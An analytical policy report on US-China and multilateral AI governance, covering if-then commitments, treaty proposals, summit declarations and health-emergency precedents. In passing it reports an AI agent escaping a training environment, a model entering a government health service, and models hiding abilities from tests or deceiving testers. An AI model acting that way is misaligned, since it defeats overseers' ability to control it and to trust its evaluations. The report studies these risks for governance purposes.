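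The first Chinese objection should matter less for AI, because a runaway agent involves nothing like a patrol off the Chinese coast, and China gains nothing by leaving the Americans unsure whether a software fault was an attack. But the need for political approval could matter more, because software can spread much faster than party leaders can meet. The governments could reduce this problem by authorising technical staff to exchange agreed facts immediately, such as which systems were affected, and leaving questions of blame to politicians.

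### Proposals for AI confidence-building measures

Researchers have suggested ways to fill these gaps, some of them years before the summit. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Navies would agree, for example, on how a drone ship should behave near another country's vessels. These rules would aim to prevent incidents, whereas the 2026 channel is used only after one has happened.

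In 2023, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley organised a workshop that produced a broader list. Besides hotlines and incident sharing, it included joint exercises, published descriptions of what a model can do, and labels that identify AI-generated content. A fake video of a president ordering an attack would be less dangerous if the other side could quickly confirm that it was fake.

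The Chinese expert in aisafetychina considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and favours narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. The suggestions include agreeing on terminology, exchanging methods for evaluating safety, and rehearsing AI emergencies jointly or in parallel. Agreed terms would settle what counts as an "incident". A rehearsal would probably be more useful, because officials would find out before a real emergency whether anyone on the other side had authority to reply.

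Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder even that. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the governments to start with the hardest subject, how to avoid losing control of the most advanced models. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines both countries can accept. Such red lines could extend the Lima statement beyond the final decision to use nuclear weapons to cover the systems that advise on it.

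These measures would leave most of the risk of catastrophe in place. If a country built a system that nobody could control, even a prompt warning to its rival might come too late to help.

### A first step or a substitute for limits

Supporters of the agreement can point out that stronger options were not available. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump rejected global regulation even after agreeing to the channel, so it is hard to believe he would have accepted a cap on AI capabilities if China had refused to discuss alerts. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as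 an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal friendship.

The case against the agreement is that it lets both leaders claim to have dealt with AI risk. In September, public concern was growing and some AI executives were warning of catastrophe. A leader under that pressure can now point to a dialogue and a hotline without slowing any company down. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 also eased public pressure, but it ended the three signatories' atmospheric tests, while the AI agreement has not visibly ended any activity.

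So far, the first reading more convincingly explains why the governments signed, and the second is a reasonable fear about what they will do next. The governments clearly made the agreement without expert consensus on the danger. There is no public evidence yet that it has changed either government's behaviour or led to stronger rules, and after ten weeks it is too early to say whether it will last.

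The channel's connection to trade is a particular weakness. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides held the September discussion within their economic and trade consultations. This put AI on the agenda of officials who already met regularly, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could interrupt the AI talks, much as the visit to Taiwan interrupted the talks on safety at sea. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could use that meeting to name the officials responsible for the channel and order a first test of it, and either side would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this.

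## If-then commitments: restrictions that take effect when evidence appears

The agreement that the United States and China reached in September 2026 provides for warnings about AI incidents, but neither published text specifies what a government would do after an alarming one. An if-then commitment settles this in advance by tying a stated action to a trigger, such as a particular test result. Governments that disagree about the risk can both sign, because one that thinks AI is safe expects never to see the trigger and a worried one expects to see it soon. AI companies have made such promises since 2023. Several added safeguards when their test results required them, but Anthropic, the first company to promise a pause, withdrew that promise in February 2026.

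### A rule that a sceptic and a worrier can both accept

Suppose two governments are deciding whether to restrict a new AI system. The sceptical one puts the chance that the system is dangerous at 1%, and the worried one puts it at 50%. Each would restrict any system it thought more than 25% likely to be dangerous, so at present only the worried government would restrict this one.

Now suppose they have a test that flags 80% of dangerous systems and, by mistake, 1% of safe ones. A government that starts with an estimate of *p* should revise it to

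0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)) after a flag, and to

0.2*p* / (0.2*p* + 0.99(1 − *p*)) after a pass.

| | Before the test | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical government | 1% | 45% | 0.2% |
| Worried government | 50% | 99% | 17% |

Both governments would want to restrict the system after a flag, when their estimates are above 25%, and would allow it after a pass, when their estimates are below 25%. They can therefore agree today to follow the test, even though their estimates will still be far apart afterwards. The sceptical government thinks the system has about a 2% chance of failing the test, so it seems to give up almost nothing by making the promise. The worried government puts that chance at about 40%.

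The deal depends on how accurate the test is. If it catches only 40% of dangerous systems, the worried government will still put the risk at about 38% after a pass. That government would want restrictions whatever the result, so it has no reason to accept the rule. False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the test catches 80% of dangerous systems but also flags 5% of safe ones, a flag raises the sceptical government's estimate of the risk to only 14%, and it will refuse to act.

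The example assumes that both governments accept the test's error rates. That would be hard, because nobody has a set of catastrophically dangerous AI systems to measure how many the test catches. Real sceptics may also find the evidence less persuasive. The test in the example multiplies the odds of danger by 80, whereas the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 expected an alarming finding from evaluators to raise the risk of catastrophe only tenfold.

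### Karnofsky's tripwires and the Seoul commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability *X*, its developer must have safeguards *Y* in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. His main example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it, and would have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model.

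A direct test of this "tripwire" would require novices to build a weapon. Karnofsky suggests instead giving them similarly difficult laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, and comparing a group that has the model with one that does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar trial in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack. Such trials are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most developers relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

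Sixteen companies made promises of this kind at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including OpenAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", as the law firm Freshfields explains. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed one.

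The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that 27 countries at the summit also agreed to develop shared thresholds, for example for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. They have not yet agreed on any, but some national rules are becoming more alike. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva security centre GCSP, notes that South Korea and China both single out models whose training takes around 10²⁶ calculations. Several governments also want tests before release and prompt reports of serious incidents.

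These rules provide much of the evidence that an if-then commitment needs, but few of the restrictions that the evidence would trigger. For example, an American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rejects compulsory licensing, so it does not oblige developers to hold back a model that does badly.

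### A conditional treaty and an immediate halt

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a two-stage Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The first stage depends on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Above an agreed amount, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

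Computation is a convenient first filter because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can track. But it is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. One proposal includes a yearly review, and some researchers would revise the limit every couple of months.

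The second stage is harder to create because the existing network of institutes has no power to stop a company and does not include China. Governments would have to give the network that power before the treaty could work, and a sceptical government might object to granting that power more than to the trigger.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, would impose restrictions without waiting for a trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI researchers, presents a draft agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP from the start. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI, but some models available in 2025 had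 already been trained with more computation than the limit allows. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms.

The United States and China would lead the governing council. To check for secret projects, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and allow large groups of chips only in monitored facilities. A group counts as large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

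Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They set a low limit on training because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous system, a case of threshold uncertainty. Their proposal corresponds to the worried government's policy before the test in the worked example. A government that puts the chance of extinction at 1% would have little reason to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, but they expect some support from governments that fear war or mass unemployment more than loss of control.

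Scher and colleagues' best argument against waiting is that a limit may become impossible to enforce before any trigger appears. AI chips could spread to more countries, and AI could begin to improve itself quickly. Governments could partly answer this objection by tracking chips now and imposing the limit later, and Scher and colleagues themselves include a version that begins in stages.

A halt also needs a condition for ending it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 public statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Under such a rule, restriction is the default and evidence of safety would lift it, much as with the suspension of radioactive dumping at sea. A sceptical government would reasonably fear that experts who cannot agree on the danger today will never agree on safety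 either.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far the most advanced AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is harsh for a first proposal, but the proposal is not an if-then commitment until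 someone specifies the first limit, the means of checking compliance and the penalties.

As a measure, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Suppose the model gave the pieces of text that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. Its average error, or "loss", is

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*,

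and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. More capable models tend to have lower scores.

One advantage of perplexity over computation is that it also reflects better algorithms and data. Its main weakness is that it misses gains from later training, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were similar, although the models came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it. Scores are also difficult to compare across companies, because companies divide text into pieces of different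 lengths and longer pieces are harder to guess.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the leading ones, with a margin of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a cap on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress.

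Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but objects to basing a limit on it because it leaves out much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The exchange did not produce a limit, but within about two weeks of each other, two rivals published figures that companies usually keep secret.

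| Proposal | Trigger | Who judges | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | A model could guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction | The developer or a regulator | No release or storage without strong safeguards |
| Seoul commitments | A risk the company has called intolerable | The company | No development or deployment |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A large training run, then unacceptable audit results | A network of national institutes | Development pauses |
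| OpenAI's limits | An agreed level of capability | Not specified | No further progress until safeguards are adequate |
| MIRI draft | None | A council led by the United States and China | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP |

The proposals with the most specific triggers mostly let companies judge whether a trigger has been met, while the two that create an international judge would require governments to give up much more control. None of these proposals yet combines a precise trigger with a judge that both Washington and Beijing have accepted.

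### What companies did when the evidence appeared

Company commitments led several developers to add safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May. Their policies required them to act before they had proof that the models were dangerous, but they only had to add filters and security and could still sell the models.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral promise and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

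These are serious reasons, and the first is a real problem for any unilateral pause. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so a government considering a similar promise from a rival would have to ask whether the rival would keep it once doing so became difficult. The difficulty with tests was also real. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision on that model's safety level but thought the process for making such decisions was "breaking down".

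In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models. Including forecasts in a trigger is a sensible way to avoid acting too late. But by the time of the filing, the policy no longer contained Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause.

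Outsiders cannot easily check such a judgement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic's February 2026 findings on this danger relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR could ask the company questions, but a foreign government would probably want its own access.

Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI had not agreed with anyone on a trigger for pausing. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that shared rules are needed so that careful companies do not fall behind. The episode suggests that a visible accident can lead a company to pause when a test score might not, but a pause would come too late if the first accident were too large to recover from.

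In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) also called for companies across the industry to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation. The principles, listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

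Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Later that month, the White House took a small step towards outside oversight with a voluntary accord between President Trump and technology executives that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. A voluntary audit can expose a problem without committing the company to stop.

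### Health emergencies in 2014 and 2020

Governments already have a global trigger for disease outbreaks. They adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and almost every country joined. A government must assess a suspicious outbreak against four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, and it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the outbreak meets any two, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours.

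The head of the WHO consults a committee of experts and then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A declaration comes with recommendations, which governments may ignore. Governments were able to agree on this procedure without knowing which disease would come next or how dangerous it would be, so it is a fairly close precedent for an agreement about unknown AI systems.

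The WHO was late to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. It announced an outbreak in Guinea in March, and by June the disease had spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling it out of control. The WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The Associated Press later obtained internal messages in which officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

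The officials' fear had some basis. In 2015, an independent panel that criticised the delay also found that nearly a quarter of WHO members had imposed travel bans or other measures that the organisation had not recommended. A country may therefore suffer for reporting an outbreak. An AI company would face the same problem if it alone had to pause after reporting a dangerous ability.

In January 2020 the WHO's expert committee was divided over the new coronavirus in China, and the WHO waited another week before declaring an emergency on 30 January. At that point fewer than 100 people outside China were known to have the virus, and none of them had died. The declaration came early enough to be useful, but many governments did little in February, which an independent panel chaired by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later called a lost month. Some governments acted only after the WHO used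 the word "pandemic" on 11 March, although the word had no legal force under the International Health Regulations at the time.

An earlier declaration would probably have helped in 2014, but in 2020 the larger problem was that the declaration required so little. On both occasions, experts also criticised having to choose between a full emergency and none. Governments responded in 2024 by adding a higher level, a "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. The United States rejected the change.

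The Regulations have lasted and led to stronger rules. They have had a mixed effect on behaviour, bringing faster reporting and a recognised alarm but failing to make governments respond to it. An AI agreement that copied them would need a more definite consequence.

### Late evidence and gamed tests

Safeguards take time to build, so a trigger has to come before the danger. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, which means acting when tests show that a dangerous ability is near. To estimate roughly how large the buffer might have to be, suppose that evaluators test models every six months and that safeguards take another six months to prepare. A model could then reach the dangerous level a year before the safeguards were ready. At the pace of progress the UN panel cites, the tasks AI can complete would become roughly three to eight times as long in that year. If danger increased with task length,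 the trigger would have to be set between an eighth and a third of the dangerous task length.

Nobody knows where that level is, so the worried government would want a large buffer. The sceptical government would want a small one, because a larger buffer also stops more safe systems. They could agree to revise the buffer's size on a schedule, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

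Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warns that a model may do badly in a test but much better with different instructions, more training or extra tools. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky proposes having skilled researchers try to get the best possible performance from the model, and keeping test questions off the public internet.

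Tests are less reliable when models can recognise them and hide their abilities. If dangerous models did this half the time, the test in the worked example would catch 40% of them instead of 80%, and the worried government would withdraw from the deal. Evaluators who work inside a company could compare test results with the model's behaviour in everyday use, which is a good reason to give them the same access as employees.

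A company could also technically comply with a limit while continuing to build more capable models, for example by moving its effort from the first stage of training to later ones. A limit that used several measures would be harder to evade, but it would also give the parties more to disagree about.

### Disputed readings and pressure from rivals

Scholefield and colleagues describe a dispute over who has to prove what. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is easier than helping someone build a weapon. Suppose a simple test flags 95% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. If the test did not flag a system, the worried government in the worked example would lower its estimate of the probability that the system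 is dangerous to about 6%, but a flag would raise the sceptical government's estimate only to about 5%. Righetti therefore suggests starting from an experiment that would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial with novices, and looking for a practical version of it.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed treaties of their own, would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. This protects against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. But the UK's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, so a strict version of this rule could block every system.

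The parties could reduce such disputes by deciding in advance what an unclear result means. As the arithmetic in the first section shows, a less burdensome measure is worthwhile at a lower probability of catastrophe than a more burdensome one. An unclear result could therefore require better security and closer monitoring but not a pause, which would need a clear result. The parties would also need to set a deadline for the judges and a rule for what happens if the judges are split, as the WHO's experts were in January 2020.

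People may also stop taking a trigger seriously once it appears. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that models have now met, or nearly met, triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as deceptive behaviour or pretending to share developers' goals, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody had promised to act on those signs, and researchers may have learned that some are less alarming than they once seemed. But people could give the same reasons every time a model meets a trigger. A company that has made a written commitment at least has to explain in public why it changed its mind, as Anthropic had to do in February 2026.

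Competition is the hardest pressure to remove. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even an agreement between the two countries might last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. A company or government that expects rivals to catch up has a strong reason to treat an unclear test result as a pass.

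One remedy is to have the same evidence trigger restrictions on everyone. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing". If one company's model showed dangerous abilities in a test, that company would stop work on it and notify the others, which would pause similar work until they had adequate precautions. No company would fall behind by being the first to report a problem. Such a pact might count as illegal collusion under competition law, so companies would probably need permission from their governments. If the pact covered the United States and China, each side would also need to verify that the other had stopped, which is another reason to start tracking chips before anyone agrees on the trigger.

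## Agreements on present AI harms: the Council of Europe convention and the summit declarations

If-then commitments require governments to agree about evidence that nobody has seen yet, but evidence of some AI harms already exists. Dutch tax officials, for example, used a risk-scoring system that helped them wrongly accuse thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Governments can accept that such harms happened without relying on forecasts, so some diplomats want to start with them and leave catastrophe for later. These diplomats now have a treaty, the Council of Europe convention, though it is not yet in force. A series of AI summits also shifted toward present harms. The later declarations attracted more signatories than the first but dropped its warning of catastrophe.

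### A treaty based on human rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding international treaty on AI. In the convention, governments promise that AI will respect the rights people already have, such as privacy and equal treatment, but they do not create new rights (Council of Europe, 2024).

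Under the convention, if an AI system significantly affects people's rights, they must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and have somewhere to complain. Governments must try to stop people from using AI to undermine elections or the independence of judges. Each government must give an independent body the powers and money to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. No court enforces the convention, so governments would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

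The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Governments must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway have promised to apply the main duties to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the treatment of public and private users to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe.

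Governments do not have to apply the convention to AI that protects their national security, although they must still respect international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. ECNL (2023), a civil society group, had argued during the negotiations that a blanket exemption was unjustified because human rights treaties already let governments restrict some rights for security reasons, as long as the restrictions are lawful, necessary and proportionate.

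The convention will take effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. If four more signatories ratified it in December, the convention could take effect in April 2027 at the earliest.

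The way the EU joined makes the remaining ratifications harder to get. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides for the EU to join without its 27 member countries, unless it fails to obtain 27 votes in the conference of the parties. The convention needs three members of the Council of Europe to ratify it, and the EU is not a member. Those three will therefore probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. The EU will also apply the convention only through existing laws, mainly its AI Act of 2024, so the one ratification so far has probably changed very little.

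These delays suggest that agreement can be hard even when the harms are undisputed. Governments can agree that AI sometimes discriminates and still disagree about whether to regulate companies or how much to reveal about their own security services. China did not help negotiate the convention, so it can join only after the convention takes effect and only if all the parties agree to invite it.

### Duties that could apply to a catastrophe

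The convention does not mention extinction or loss of control. But an AI catastrophe would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, so a government could reasonably interpret several of the convention's duties as covering that danger.

| Duty | Possible use against catastrophic risk | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 16) | Governments must consider the severity as well as the probability of harm, and require tests before release "where appropriate" | Each government decides what is appropriate |
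| Consider bans (Article 16) | Governments must assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban | They do not have to impose one, and the duty concerns uses of AI, not its development |
| Oversee compliance (Article 26) | An independent body would have legal powers and technical staff | It would check only the convention's own duties |
| Exchange information (Article 25) | Governments share information on significant risks, including those found in research | They do so "as appropriate", with no deadline |

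The convention's largest gap is AI systems that developers have not yet released. It does not generally cover research and development, except for tests that could interfere with human rights. The internal OpenAI exercise in which a model entered an Australian government health service might count as such a test. The convention probably would not cover a model that learned to deceive its testers but never left the laboratory, even if that model was more dangerous.

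The convention would also be difficult to strengthen. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, whereas two-thirds of the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals for all parties. Willing governments could negotiate a separate agreement under the convention, as its preamble allows, but it would not bind the others.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

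Governments could sign the summit declarations more quickly because none of them was legally binding. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories recognised problems such as bias and threats to privacy but concentrated on the most capable models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They gave the developers of these models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but set no limits.

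In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate their work on the science of AI safety (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). The next day a larger group of ministers signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which contains the promise of shared risk thresholds described in the previous section. The Independent reported that, besides help with weapons, the risks could include AI that evades human oversight through deception. China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024).

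France widened the agenda at the Paris summit in February 2025 to include jobs, energy use and poorer countries' access to AI. The final statement included brief praise for the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but no warning of catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance.

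At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian hosts emphasised economic development and wider access to AI. The United States and Britain both signed the declaration this time. It supported secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary measures, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so the US signature suggests that the declaration required little.

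| Summit text | Who signed | Notable absences | Treatment of severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending | Warning of possible catastrophic harm, from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Promise to define thresholds, with examples |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States and Britain | Praise for earlier safety work |
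| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | No leading AI power | General support for security and trust |

### Did a wider agenda gain signatures?

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations' statements about severe risk became much vaguer. The vaguer wording may not fully explain the increase, because the later hosts also invited more countries. Every country at Bletchley signed, so different wording could not have added many signatories there.

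The Paris summit is the clearest evidence that a broad agenda does not attract everyone. Its declaration gained the support of dozens of countries but lost that of the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. The United States had also changed presidents three weeks before the summit, and the new administration might have refused a narrow text on catastrophe even more firmly. The United States joined again at New Delhi, where the measures were voluntary, which suggests that the burden on governments mattered more than the number of subjects.

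The ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' statement in Seoul were the smallest group, but they may have achieved the most. They went on to form most of the network of AI safety institutes, which still runs joint tests. The ministers' more ambitious promise has not yet produced any shared thresholds. Bletchley's most lasting result was probably the International AI Safety Report.

### The call for red lines

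Campaigners have tried to address present and future harms together. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the UN General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit. The dangers they listed included engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations.

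The organisers' examples of possible red lines also covered both kinds of harm. They included existing practices, such as mass surveillance and AI systems that pretend to be human, as well as systems that copy themselves without permission or control nuclear weapons. People who fear extinction and people who think talk of it is a distraction can therefore support the same list for different reasons. Stix and Maas had proposed this kind of cooperation between the two camps of researchers.

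A combined list is harder for governments to agree on. China might accept a ban on self-copying AI but refuse to give up surveillance that its security services value. The United States might instead reject some of the limits on companies. If governments had to accept every item, one unpopular red line could block the rest. They could avoid this by adopting each red line separately, but the campaign would then lose some of the strength it gets from uniting different groups. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaigners wanted.

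### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree on four points, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
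- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham mainly warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which Burnham called a "dangerous tipping point". Britain's AI Security Institute supported the warning in a letter, writing that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But Burnham also cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which AI tools had apparently made possible. A government that doubts AI will ever escape control can still want prompt reports of such attacks.

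The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the EU, so a compact could reach every leading AI power. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member could weaken or block the text. Xi has already endorsed human control of AI, but Trump opposes global regulation. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker.

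The four points postpone the difficult decisions, such as which incidents developers must report and what happens if the independent experts find a serious problem. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Britain's record may weaken its case. It wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and it had not ratified the Council of Europe convention two years after signing.

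### Can rules for present harms carry heavier duties?

Supporters of starting with present harms argue that governments need much the same institutions to address catastrophic risks. An agency that investigates biased recruitment software has to learn to demand records from a company, hire technical staff and test a system it did not build. If it also collects incident reports, companies get used to filing them. Governments could later add dangerous capabilities to the agency's duties instead of creating a regulator during a crisis.

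The EU's AI Act is the best example of a law designed mainly for present harms that was extended to cover some of the most severe ones before it was finished. The European Commission's 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they added duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must now assess and reduce "systemic risks", which under the accompanying code of practice include loss of control and help with biological weapons.

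The precedent is less useful for a treaty than for a national law. The EU can adopt laws by majority vote and enforce them with fines, neither of which is possible under the Council of Europe convention. The EU also had to create a new AI Office to supervise the general-purpose models. The heavier duties could be added to the existing law, but the people enforcing them still needed different expertise.

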